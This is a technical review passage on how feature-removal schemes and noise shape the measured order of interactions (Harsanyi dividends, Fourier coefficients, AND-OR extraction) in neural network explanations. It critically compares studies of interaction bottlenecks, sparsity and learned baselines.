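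Averaging over background rows removes only the errors that differ between backgrounds. If mixing two images always lowers a network's confidence by the same amount, that drop remains in the average however many rows we use. If we draw new rows for each subset instead of reusing the same ones, sampling error adds more independent noise.

### Removing noise during extraction

Chen and colleagues try to remove the noise while learning how to divide each masked output into an AND part and an OR part. They learn an error term for each masked output along with the division, limited to 2% of the gap between the full output and the output with everything masked. In two versions of the language model BERT, the remaining interactions still reproduced the masked outputs closely.

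The choice of limit can greatly affect the order profile. Later work from the same group sets it at 1%. By the worst-case calculation above, 1% corrections to the outputs for ten features could remove dividends with a total size of 590 times the gap. The method looks for the corrections that reduce total strength the most, and small corrections affect high-order dividends the most. It therefore tends to lower the high-order share, whether the irregularities it removes are meaningless or part of how the network works.

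The division is also unstable. Chen and colleagues ran the basic sparse extraction twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting values. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions had only 21% in common.

Another approach is to extract the interactions first and then test whether they look like noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Its first test measures how much the positive and negative interactions in a group cancel out, by dividing the absolute value of their sum by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio was close to zero for the interactions that disappeared during fine-tuning, which were mostly of high order.

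Strong cancellation is weak evidence of noise, because both pure noise and some simple rules would easily pass this test. We calculate a ratio of about 0.0002 for pure noise with ten features. The ratio is about 0.001 for a rule that outputs 1 if any of ten features is present, and about 0.003 for the count that stops at 5.

The second test is whether a language model with a different architecture has the same interaction with the same sign. Almost none of the interactions that disappeared during fine-tuning passed. Among those that survived, the ones that passed made up more than half of the total strength in most cases. This is better evidence, because independent errors in two networks would rarely agree. The test can still mislead if both networks respond to masked text in the same strange way.

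### Random-presence removal

The other option is to change the removal scheme so that it does not amplify noise. Under random-presence removal, each absent feature keeps its real value with probability one half, and otherwise we mask it, for example with a baseline value. Let v and m be the value function and dividends under ordinary masking. The new value function is:

v_r(S) = average of v(S ∪ Q) over all subsets Q of the features outside S

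We can write this in terms of the ordinary dividends. The dividend m(T) contributes to v(S ∪ Q) only if every feature in T is present. The features of T that belong to S are always present, and each of the others is present half the time. So:

v_r(S) = sum over all T of m(T) · (1/2)^(number of features of T outside S)

To find the new dividend of a set A, we take the alternating sum of v_r(S) over the subsets S of A, one m(T) at a time. If A contains a feature that is not in T, adding that feature to S makes no difference to the contribution of m(T), and the terms cancel in pairs. If all of A is inside T, each feature in A raises the weight of m(T) from 1/2 to 1 when it becomes present, and the alternating sum keeps the difference of 1/2. Each feature of T outside A stays random throughout and contributes another factor of 1/2. The result is:

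m_r(A) = sum over all T ⊇ A of m(T)/2^|T|

These dividends are already familiar from another field under a different name. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, a method for finding interactions in language models, define the Fourier coefficient of a set A as:

F(A) = (1/2^n) · sum over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ A| · v(S)

If we write v(S) as a sum of ordinary dividends m(T), the terms where T does not contain all of A cancel, and each remaining term has weight (−1)^|A|/2^|T|. So F(A) = (−1)^|A| · m_r(A).

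In the hotel example, the ordinary dividends were 100 for the empty set, 40 for the sea view, 30 for the balcony and 80 for the pair. Under random presence, the dividends are 80/4 = 20 for the pair, 40/2 + 80/4 = 40 for the view, 30/2 + 80/4 = 35 for the balcony, and 155, the average of the four prices, for the empty set. The total is still 250, but the pair's share of the strength on non-empty sets falls from 53% to 21%.

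Part of the pair's dividend has moved to the single features because each is now measured with the other present half the time. For a single feature, m_r is half of its Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value that sums m(T)/2^(|T|−1) over every set T containing the feature. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula.

Under random presence, v_r(S) still depends on the real values of the absent features, so random presence does not strictly remove them. It is therefore not subset-compliant, and the link between value functions and decompositions of the model does not apply to it.

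The dividends m_r(A) are more stable than ordinary dividends because each is a sum of all 2^n masked outputs with plus and minus signs, divided by 2^n. Changing every output by at most e therefore changes each dividend by at most e. Independent noise of variance s² in the outputs gives every dividend the same variance, s²/2^n. For the additive model with ten features and noise of 0.001, we calculate that order 1 holds 95% of the strength with these dividends, compared with 16% with ordinary dividends.

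This stability led one research group to switch from ordinary dividends to Fourier coefficients. The group's earlier paper, *Learning to Understand*, presents a fast algorithm for finding the few large ordinary dividends of a function. To show that the algorithm tolerates noise, the paper assumes errors of equal variance on the sums of dividends that the algorithm works with, but independent errors on the model's outputs would give these sums unequal variances. In *SPEX* (2025), Kang, Butler and colleagues report that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because ordinary dividends amplify noise. Their new method, which uses Fourier coefficients, handles inputs with about 1,000 features.

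### AND and parity

The two kinds of dividend can give opposite descriptions of the same function. The AND of n features outputs 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. At the instance where every feature is 1, a zero baseline gives this function only one nonzero dividend, equal to 1, on the full set, as for the product of bits. Under random presence, that dividend contributes 1/2^n to every subset, so all 2^n dividends are equal, as they were with a baseline of 1/2.

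In the running example with three bits, this gives 1/8 to every set. Marginal removal on independent fair bits gives the same result because, under both schemes, an absent bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of present features is even and −1 if it is odd, shows the opposite pattern. Its outputs change sign in step with the alternating signs in the ordinary dividend formula, so all the terms in a dividend have the same sign. Every set of k features therefore has a dividend of size 2^k, which is the worst case described at the start of the section. Under random presence, every dividend is zero except the one on the full set, which has size 1.

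The table gives the share of absolute strength at order six or above for ten features, by our calculation:

| Masked outputs | Ordinary dividends | Random presence |
|---|---|---|
| AND of all features | 100% | 38% |
| Parity | 79% | 100% |
| Count that stops at 5 | 99.5% | 19% |
| Independent noise | 60% | 38% |

If all ordinary dividends above order d are zero, then all Fourier coefficients above order d are zero too, and vice versa. But the schemes differ in which orders have most of the strength, and when people call a real network low-order, they usually mean that most of its strength is at low orders.

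Researchers who use Fourier coefficients call a function "low-degree" if its large coefficients belong to small sets. They often test this by measuring how well those coefficients predict the output under random masks. The count that stops at 5 is clearly low-degree by that test, because its first- and second-order Fourier terms account for 96% of the variance in its output over all masks. Yet almost all of its ordinary dividend strength is at order six or above.

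So the claim that a model has a low-degree Fourier spectrum and the claim that its dividends are low-order need separate evidence. Findings that language models have low-degree spectra do not show how their ordinary dividends are distributed over the orders. The two claims are not always distinguished in the literature. For example, *SPEX* defines low degree by Fourier coefficients, but the work it cites in support includes *Learning to Understand*, which measured ordinary dividends.

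## What has been measured about interaction order in deep networks

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* reports that a network is "more likely to encode both too simple and too complex interactions" and usually fails to learn those in between. This is a weaker claim than that high-order interactions dominate deep networks. For tabular data, a footnote goes further and suggests that classification may depend mainly on high-order interactions, but only as a possible reason for a difference between two sets of curves. Later papers, many with some of the same authors, find mostly low-order dividends and report that high orders appear when a network overfits.

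Since the paper uses "order" for context size, even its weaker claim is not directly about the order of dividends.

### The interaction bottleneck

Take two features i and j, and let the context S be a set of other features that are present. The interaction of the pair in that context is

v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction between features i and j is the amount by which the presence of j changes the effect of i. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* averages this amount over contexts of the same size, takes the absolute value of each pair's average, and then averages over pairs and inputs. Positive and negative interactions of the same pair can therefore cancel in the first average.

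The image experiments used the standard image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets. The researchers divided each image into 16×16 patches and set absent patches to the average pixel value. The output was the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1−p)). There are too many contexts to test them all, so the researchers sampled 50 correctly classified images, 200 pairs of nearby patches per image, and 100 contexts for each pair and context size. Interactions were strong when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were present, and weak when about half were present. Small networks trained on two tabular data sets, with 10 and 12 features, showed a similar pattern.

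In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) extended the measurements to five vision transformers, five networks for 3D point clouds and four language models, including BERT. They found the same U-shape in all of them. It appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and then changed little. They call this the interaction bottleneck and consider it universal.

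### What a context size contains

To compare these results with an order profile, we need to express them in dividends. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that the interaction of i and j in context S is the sum of the dividends m({i,j} ∪ L) over all subsets L of S. Averaging over all contexts of c features gives

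average interaction at context size c = sum over all L of ["c choose l" / "n−2 choose l"] · m({i,j} ∪ L)

Here L runs over all subsets of the other n − 2 features, and l is the number of features in L. The fraction is the probability that a random context of c features contains all of L.

The interaction between two features equals the pair's own dividend when the context is empty. When all other features are present, every weight is 1, and the interaction is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain the pair, from order 2 to order n. Interactions measured in large contexts therefore combine high-order dividends with lower-order ones.

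A U-shape can arise even without high-order dividends. Suppose a model has ten features, every pair has a dividend of 1, every triple has a dividend of −1/4, and all other dividends are zero. With c other features present, the average interaction of any pair is 1 − c/4. Its absolute value is 1 with no other features present, 0 with four, and 1 again with all eight, which is a perfect bottleneck by the context measure.

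The output of this model depends only on how many features are present. With zero to ten features, it is 0, 0, 1, 2.75, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.25, 14, 15 and 15. So a classifier can show the bottleneck if its score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as more of an image becomes visible.

The measures can also differ in the other direction. For the rule that outputs 1 if any of ten features is present, two features interact only when the other eight are absent. All the strength in the context measure is therefore at context size zero, its lowest "order". But the rule has 1,023 equally strong dividends, with a mean order of about 5.

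The bottleneck curve also does not show how much each context size contributes to the prediction, because it leaves out the weights on the interactions. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* writes the output as a weighted sum of pair interactions, with weights proportional to n − 1 − c, where n is the number of features and c is the number of other features present. An interaction with every other feature present counts only 1/(n − 1) as much as an equally strong one with no context, or 1/255 for 256 patches.

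### A U-shape from averaging alone

Averaging over contexts can produce a U-shape by itself. There are "n−2 choose c" contexts of size c, so there is only one at each end of the range and there are many in the middle. If a pair's interactions vary independently around zero from context to context, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. For ten features:

| Context size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
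|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Strength from independent variation | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Learning strength in the proof | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The second row of strengths comes from a theorem discussed below. The first row applies exactly when the masked outputs are purely independent noise, because a pair's interactions in two different contexts of the same size share no masked output. The strengths for such noise form a symmetrical U by context size, which looks like a bottleneck, but its dividends show the opposite pattern, with a hump at the middle orders.

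The proof of the bottleneck applies the same averaging to gradients, which determine how training changes a network's weights. It assumes that the gradients of a pair's interactions average to zero and are independent across contexts. The gradient for a middle context size is then an average of many unrelated terms that largely cancel, so training should strengthen interactions at that size less. Deng and colleagues call the number of contexts "contextual variability" and present it as the cause of the bottleneck.

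I find this explanation unconvincing because the contexts overlap. The pair's own dividend enters its interaction in every context, so averaging cannot remove it, and contexts that share features also share higher-order dividends. Independence is a natural assumption for noise, but not for a network with a few strong low-order dividends. Deng and colleagues say they tested the zero-mean assumption, but a mean of zero across all pairs and contexts does not make the contexts of one pair independent.

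Second, the formula predicts a very lopsided curve because it includes the weight n − 1 − c. The learning strength with every other feature present is 1/(n−1) of the strength with no context. The predicted strength also falls far too steeply if n is the real number of patches. With 256 patches, a single context feature reduces it by a factor of about 16. To match the measured curves, both papers replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are redundant. Since this number is adjustable, the close match is only weak support for the theory.

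Independent variation cannot explain all of the image results either. With 100 sampled contexts, it would reduce the strength to about a tenth at nearly every context size and leave peaks only at the extreme ends. The measured strength was already high with 5% of the patches present and still high with 95%, so something else must contribute, possibly the S-shaped response described above. Taking the absolute value in each context before averaging would help measure how much of the U-shape comes from averaging, because independent variation of constant size would then give a flat line.

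### Training networks to change the curve

Both papers also trained networks to have stronger or weaker interactions at chosen context sizes. Their method takes the difference between a network's outputs on two versions of an image, one with more patches masked than the other. An added training objective rewards the network for classifying correctly from this difference, or for failing to.

This changed the curves as intended but had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ordinary AlexNet classified 88.5% of test images correctly. Versions that favoured small, medium and large contexts reached 87.0%, 86.7% and 88.7%. So networks with very different curves can classify complete images almost equally well. This is possible because ordinary training does little to determine how they respond to masked images.

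The context measure is related to robustness and overfitting, even though it does not measure the order of dividends. Deng and colleagues attacked versions of an eight-layer network on census data with small input changes designed to cause errors. The ordinary network was right 39% of the time, the version that favoured small contexts 45%, and the version that favoured large contexts 2%. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet that favoured large contexts had the largest gap between its training and test losses.

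### The proof of sparse dividends

The work on dividends themselves reaches a different conclusion, which is that only a few of the 2^n dividends are large. Ren and colleagues prove a version of this from three conditions. Let u(k) be the average output over all masked inputs with k features present, minus the output with everything masked. The conditions are:

- No dividend has an order above some limit M.
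- The average u(k) never decreases as k grows.
- The average does not fall too fast under masking: for j < k, u(j) is at least (j/k)^p · u(k), where p is a positive constant.

The proof works with A(r), the sum of all dividends of order r. A set of r features lies inside a random set of k features with probability "k choose r" / "n choose r", so

u(k) = sum over r from 1 to M of ["k choose r" / "n choose r"] · A(r)

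The conditions on masking keep every u(k) between 0 and k^p · u(1), which limits each A(r) to roughly a power of n. The ratio η is |A(r)| divided by the sum of the absolute dividends of order r, so it is close to zero when positive and negative dividends cancel. At most |A(r)|/(τ·η) dividends of order r can exceed a threshold τ.

The two conditions on u(k) concern only masked outputs, so whether a network satisfies them can depend on the removal scheme. If a classifier's score drops sharply under a black baseline once a few patches are missing, p is large and the bound is of little use.

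The limit on order has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that all derivatives of the network above order M are zero, which depends only on the network. The proof needs only the weaker version, that all dividends above order M are zero, which also depends on how features are removed. In either version, the absence of very high orders is an assumption of the proof, so the theorem cannot be evidence for it.

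The bound is also weakest where high-order dividends are most likely to be a problem. When dividends cancel almost completely, η is tiny and the bound is very large. Ren and colleagues discuss this case and list others in which dividends are not sparse, including noisy outputs, parity and periodic functions. They also list a network that recognises sky if any of many patches is blue, and suggest treating such an OR as a single concept and removing it first.

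The conditions were tested on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, with 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading passages. Ten meaningful words were chosen in each sentence, and different combinations of them were masked while the other words were left in place. In 85% to 90% of sentences, the average output rose steadily with the number of chosen words left unmasked. The value of p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5, but it was between about 10 and 20 for a small network trained to recognise parity.

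The language models had on average 29 to 51 dividends above 5% of the largest one, out of 1,024 possible. The theoretical bounds were between 184 and 293. The comparison used a maximum order M of 9, which excludes only the dividend of all ten words, so the result is good evidence of sparsity but weak evidence about order.

The plots by order show that the average strength of a single interaction is close to zero at high orders. But a ten-word input has 252 sets of five words and only 10 single words, so the fifth and first orders would have the same total strength if the average fifth-order interaction were only 4% as strong as the average first-order one. The plots were also made after a correction of up to 4% of the gap between the full and fully masked outputs, which tends to remove high-order dividends. They show that individual high-order interactions are weak after this correction,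 but not that high orders have a small share of the total strength.

### How AND-OR extraction affects order

The same plots use AND-OR extraction, the learned split into AND and OR parts described earlier, as does most of the later work. With a free number g(T) for each masked output v(T), the two parts are:

- v_and(T) = v(T)/2 + g(T)
- v_or(T) = v(T)/2 − g(T)

An optimiser sets the numbers g(T) to minimise the total absolute strength of the AND and OR interactions. The two parts add up to v(T) for any g(T), so an exact match with the network's outputs is not evidence that a particular split is right.

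The method works well for the OR of ten features, which it can describe with a single interaction. In other cases the objective doesn't determine the order profile. Consider a rule that outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present, with every absent feature set to 0. Two ways of writing it are:

| Description of the rule | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
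| AND interactions only | 0 | +1 for each of three pairs | −2 | 5 |
| AND and OR interactions | +1 for each of three features | 0 | −1 for the AND, −1 for the OR | 5 |

Both descriptions give the right output for every masked input. No split has a total strength below 5, so the optimisation does not favour either. The first description has 60% of its strength at order 2 and none at order 1, and the second has the reverse. Ties and near-ties like this may help explain why Chen and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, found so little overlap between two runs on the same sentence.

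AND-OR profiles can still be compared if the settings stay the same, for example to follow one network during training. They are less suitable for measuring how much high-order interaction a network has in absolute terms.

### How order changes during training

After finding mostly medium orders in untrained networks, Ren and colleagues tracked how the AND-OR profile changed during training. They used image classifiers, BERT models and a network for 3D point clouds. First, the medium and high orders shrank and low orders came to dominate. Later, interactions of higher and higher order appeared. This second phase began at about the time the gap between test loss and training loss started to grow, a common sign of overfitting.

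One explanation of the second phase treats training as a regression on interactions with noise that gradually decreases. The variance of the noise doubles with each extra feature in an interaction, as it does for dividends. In effect, the regression penalises each extra feature, so the network learns low-order interactions first and higher-order ones as the noise fades. The predicted profiles matched the measured ones well. But the target interactions come from the fully trained network, and the noise level at each stage is chosen to give the best match, so the theory describes the sequence more than it predicts it.

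*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines overfitting in AlexNet and two VGG networks. Just before overfitting began, the networks had mostly low-order interactions. During overfitting, they gained high-order interactions whose positive and negative effects largely cancelled, but only on some training images. Images with a high loss tended to have many such interactions, while easy images usually kept mostly low-order ones. An average over all images would hide this difference.

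The set of affected images depended mainly on the parameters in the network's early layers. Two networks with different early layers had completely different sets of affected images, even with the same architecture and training data. This suggests that these high-order interactions reflect chance differences between training runs more than the task.

In a separate test on four networks, Zhang and colleagues compared the average interactions on training data with those on test data and found less overlap at higher orders. They conclude that high-order interactions generalise poorly, but noise would produce the same decline because it affects high-order interactions more strongly. Noise does not as easily explain why high-order interactions appeared on particular images during overfitting, unless overfitting also makes the network's response to masked images more irregular, which the experiments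 do not rule out. For images, they masked features inside the network rather than pixels, so those results concern interactions between internal features of patches.

### Language models

Recent studies of language models similarly find that low-order interactions are stable and high-order ones are unstable. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open models, including several versions of Qwen and LLaMA, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. It examined how strongly each model predicted a particular next word, and typically found 50 to 150 AND and OR interactions per prompt.

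An interaction counted as shared if two models had it with the same sign. Shared interactions tended to be of lower order and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. Interactions found in only one model tended to be of higher order and largely cancelled each other out, so most of the net score came from the shared ones. Models with different architectures and training data would rarely share an artifact of masking, so these results are good evidence that many low-order interactions are real. They are weaker evidence that the unshared interactions are noise, because two models can also differ in what they have learned.

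Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. They masked words in the questions and answers and then made small changes to the surrounding prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when a model chose the same answer, 60% to 80% of its strongest interactions changed sign or changed considerably in size. High-order interactions were the most sensitive.

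The dividend formula amplifies small changes in masked outputs, so high-order interactions would be sensitive even if a model processed both prompts in nearly the same way. The factors that make models less sensitive are more informative. Interactions were more stable in larger models, fine-tuned models, models that use all their parameters for every word, and models given worked examples, but mainly at low orders. High-order interactions remained unstable.

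Qin and colleagues also found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the masked outputs closely. This is again evidence of sparsity rather than low order, because a function with one strong interaction among all its features would give the same result.

### Low-degree Fourier spectra

SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, study language models through Fourier coefficients instead of Harsanyi dividends. In SPEX, Kang and colleagues look for a small number of large coefficients, mostly on small sets of features. On long inputs, these coefficients reproduced a model's masked outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately. So the models' responses to masking involve interactions, and a few of these interactions capture much of the response.

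In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues report that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets often do too. They use this hierarchy to find interactions with about a tenth as many model runs.

A few AND interactions would produce this kind of hierarchy, because an AND of three words gives Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude to all subsets of those words. The coefficients on single words and pairs can therefore come from one third-order interaction.

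### The studies side by side

| Study | Networks and features | Absent features | What "order" counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*; Deng and colleagues | Networks for images, text, point clouds and tables; 16×16 patches per image in the first paper | Mean values | Other features present when measuring a pair | Strong at both ends, weak in the middle |
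| Sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues | Three language models; 10 words per sentence | Fixed baseline | Features in a dividend | 29 to 51 large dividends out of 1,024 |
| Training study by Ren and colleagues | Networks for images, text and point clouds; 10 patches per image | Fixed baseline | Features in an AND or OR interaction | Medium orders first, then low, then rising |
| Overfitting study by Zhang and colleagues | AlexNet and VGG; internal features of image patches | Usually mean values | Features in an AND or OR interaction | High orders appear on some images during overfitting |
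| Lou and colleagues | 15 language models; words or phrases | Fixed "no-information" vector | Features in an AND or OR interaction | Shared interactions have lower order |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 language models; words in questions and answers | Mask token or vector | Features in an AND or OR interaction | High orders react most to prompt changes |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Language models; up to about 1,000 features in SPEX | Masked at random | Features in a Fourier coefficient | A few large coefficients, mostly on small sets |

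Apart from SPEX and ProxySPEX, these studies are not independent. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of every paper in the first five rows, and Wen Shen, the corresponding author of the prompt study, also worked on two of them. The overlapping studies share much of their method, including fixed values for absent features. Their agreement that low orders are more stable therefore does not show whether the same networks would have similar profiles under marginal or conditional removal.

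## Comparing removal schemes on the same network

Most of the studies in the previous section used only one removal scheme, so their results don't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the scheme. Separating them requires keeping the network fixed and changing only what it receives in place of the absent features. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), another version of the paper that defined correct baselines, did this for small image classifiers.

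### What masking leaves behind

They took 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and 20 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, divided each image into an 8×8 grid, and masked some squares at random. If masking really removes a square, every dividend whose set contains that square should disappear, and no new dividends should appear. Their ratio R tests this using the total absolute strength of the dividends in three images:

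R = average of (strength in the masked image − strength in white noise) / strength in the original image

They subtract the white-noise term because a network has weak dividends even on an image with no content. In one of their comparisons, the average dividend had a size of 5.53 on a normal image and 0.23 on white noise. A low R is supposed to mean that masking removed most of the old dividends and created few new ones.

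| What fills the masked squares | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean of each pixel | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn given the visible squares | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the standard choices, filling with the mean works best on the digits and worst on the photographs, probably because of how each filling looks against its surroundings. A black square across a white stroke cuts the stroke in two, which can make one digit look like another, while the mean leaves only a grey smudge. In a colour photograph, the mean leaves a grey patch with visible edges. However, the table uses only 20 images per data set and gives no measure of spread, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance.

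R also doesn't separate the old strength that remains from the new strength that masking creates. A value of 0.4 could mean that 40% of the old strength remains and nothing is new, or that 10% remains and masking created the other 30%.

The dividends of sets with no masked square should also remain. If each square is masked with probability 1/2, a set of k squares has no masked square with probability 1/2^k. Perfect removal would then leave half of the first-order strength but only 0.1% of the tenth-order strength. All else being equal, R is therefore lower when the strength is at high orders, so it is a poor way to evaluate a baseline that moves strength to high orders.

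Computing the dividends of a masked image also requires a removal scheme. If that scheme uses the same fixed baseline as the masking, every dividend involving a masked square becomes zero and all the others stay the same, so R cannot exceed 1. The value of 1.17 therefore means that either the estimate was inaccurate, which is possible because 64 squares have about 18 billion billion subsets, or the dividends were measured against a second reference, in which case R also depends on that reference.

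### Learning a baseline

The learned baseline in the table comes from an optimisation. Ideally, Ren and colleagues would choose the baseline that leaves the fewest dividends above a threshold, counted over many images.

Counting all the dividends for every candidate baseline would take far too long, so the baseline is instead chosen to minimise the total strength of the dividends up to some order k. Incorrect baselines break a high-order interaction into lower-order ones, so penalising low orders should restore the original interaction.

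Even this is too slow for images. In practice, they penalise the effect of adding one feature i to a small context S, which is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This equals the sum of the dividends m({i} ∪ L) over all subsets L of S, so if S has m features, the sum includes no dividends above order m + 1. They used contexts of up to 20% of the features for images and 50% for tables. Learning a baseline took between one and four hours per network.

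The method was tested on 100 generated functions whose correct baselines were all 0 or 1. A learned value was counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the answer. About 98% to 99% were correct, whether learning started from 0, 0.5 or 1. The results from starting at 1 are the most convincing, because most of the correct baselines in the paper's printed examples are 0, and a value that started at 0 would match those without any learning. On the published test functions described earlier, the method found 53 to 56 of the 61 baselines.

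However, the correct answers in this test were chosen by the same criterion that the method optimises, as the values that switch off the most patterns. The test therefore shows that the optimisation finds values that meet this criterion, but not that those values represent the absence of a feature.

Their test of Shapley values has a similar problem, because the answer key assumes the simplest way of writing each function. The learned baselines scored 100%, the zero baseline 83% and the mean baseline 73%. On a decision tree built from MNIST pixels, the learned baseline scored 96.8% and the alternatives about 93%. With a slightly different rule for building the tree, all of them scored between 90.8% and 90.9%.

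### Does the simplest explanation show the absent state?

Ren and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor to argue that the baseline producing the fewest interactions probably shows the network's real logic. This cannot be right for a single image, because setting the baseline equal to the image itself produces the fewest interactions, yet it gives every non-empty set a dividend of zero and so explains nothing.

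The criterion therefore needs one baseline shared by many instances, so that a value which hides a feature in one instance exposes it in another. The product of three bits shows how well this works. The table counts the non-zero dividends on non-empty sets, added up over every row that occurs in the data:

| Shared baseline | Independent bits | Copied bits | Orders found on the copied bits |
|---|---|---|---|
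| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 19 | 7 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 56 | 14 | 1, 2 and 3 |

On independent bits, sharing solves the problem and (0, 0, 0) is clearly the best baseline. Three baselines tie on copied bits. Each leaves a single dividend of size 1, whose order can be 3, 2 or 1 depending on the baseline. With (0, 1, 1), for example, the second and third bits already equal their baselines at the instance (1, 1, 1), so only the first bit has any effect.

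So when features depend on each other, the simplest explanation does not always determine the order of interaction. A penalty on orders 1 and 2 breaks the tie in favour of (0, 0, 0), which puts everything at order 3. Neighbouring pixels are more like copied bits than independent ones, so ties or near-ties could well arise in images.

Ren and colleagues allow inputs to share a baseline or have separate ones, and one of their experiments shows the risk of separate baselines. They used an adversarial image, one with small changes designed to mislead the network, as the initial baseline. Learning moved this baseline towards the original image, reducing the distance from 2.33 to 0.43 for one network on MNIST and from 1.19 to 1.11 for a network on CIFAR-10.

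They take this as a sign that the method removes abnormal high-order interactions. But if they computed the loss on the original image, the baseline was only moving towards the trivial solution. (They can't have computed it on the adversarial image alone, since the loss would have started at zero and the baseline would have stayed put.)

### What a learned baseline can say about order

Ren and colleagues also plotted the average strength of the dividends at each order for a network trained on census data. The low-order dividends were weaker with the learned baseline than with a zero baseline. But they learned the baseline with a loss designed to weaken low-order dividends, so a profile computed with it is not independent evidence that high-order interactions dominate the network.

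The loss cannot create interactions, because no change of baseline can raise the highest order of interaction in a function. On an additive network, penalising first-order dividends only moves each baseline to a value where the feature's contribution equals its median over the data. Sharing the baseline across many images limits the loss further, because there are few numbers to adjust.

I think this reply holds for the existence of high-order interactions but not for their share, because changing only the baseline moved the third-order share of the three-bit product from 14% to 100%. A learned baseline is more useful for testing low-order interactions. If much of their strength remains after the baseline has been optimised to remove it, the choice of baseline is unlikely to be the cause.

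### Missingness bias

The R test checks for dividends that masking creates. Other research examines a simpler symptom called missingness bias, a shift in the network's predictions towards certain classes when parts of the input are missing. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, although the tumour is still visible.

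The bias measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match. The measure is flawed because a low score is not the same as a correct response to missing information. For example, if 60% of scans are healthy, an ideal forecaster who sees nothing should answer "healthy" every time, which would give a bias of 0.51.

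The effect of the bias on an order profile depends on how it grows as more of the input disappears. Suppose an image has ten regions and masking lowers the tumour score by up to 1. We calculate that the bias adds these dividends:

| How the score falls | Dividends added by the bias |
|---|---|
| By 0.1 for each masked region | 0.1 for each single region |
| By 1 as soon as any region is masked | 1 for the full set of ten |
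| By 1 once more than half are masked | Total strength of 5,503, with 95% at order six or above |

The same maximum drop in the score can appear as ten small main effects, as one ten-way interaction, or as thousands of units of strength, mostly from high-order interactions. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on what fraction of the input is masked, but predicted classes alone don't show which of these patterns the score follows. Researchers who measure dividends could find out by plotting the average score against the number of regions present.

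Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores with a linear formula fitted to masked inputs. It reduced the bias on medical images, questions and tables, often by more than retraining did. The remedy may not change the order profile, because a constant added to every masked output cancels out of all the dividends on non-empty sets, and rescaling a score multiplies them all by the same factor. The formula can also mix the scores of different classes, which mixes their dividends in the same proportions.

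They recommend fitting a separate formula for each masked fraction, which changes the profile. But the corrected score can jump where the formula changes, and the last row of the table shows how a jump can affect the high orders.

### Dropping patches and training with masks

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and can process any subset of them, so one can drop patches instead of painting them black. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the 2022 paper that introduced the measure above, compares the two methods on the same kind of transformer. It reports less bias when patches are dropped than when they are painted black. With either method, the transformers were less biased than a ResNet, a standard image network that needs a complete grid of pixels.

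XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, has built-in handling for missing values. Sridhar and colleagues found that, on two medical data sets, the bias was worse with this handling than with filling in the mean.

Another option is to train the network on masked inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. In the 2022 paper, explanations of a ResNet retrained this way highlighted the main object more and the background less. However, retraining produces a different network, so we cannot use it to learn how the original one combines its features.

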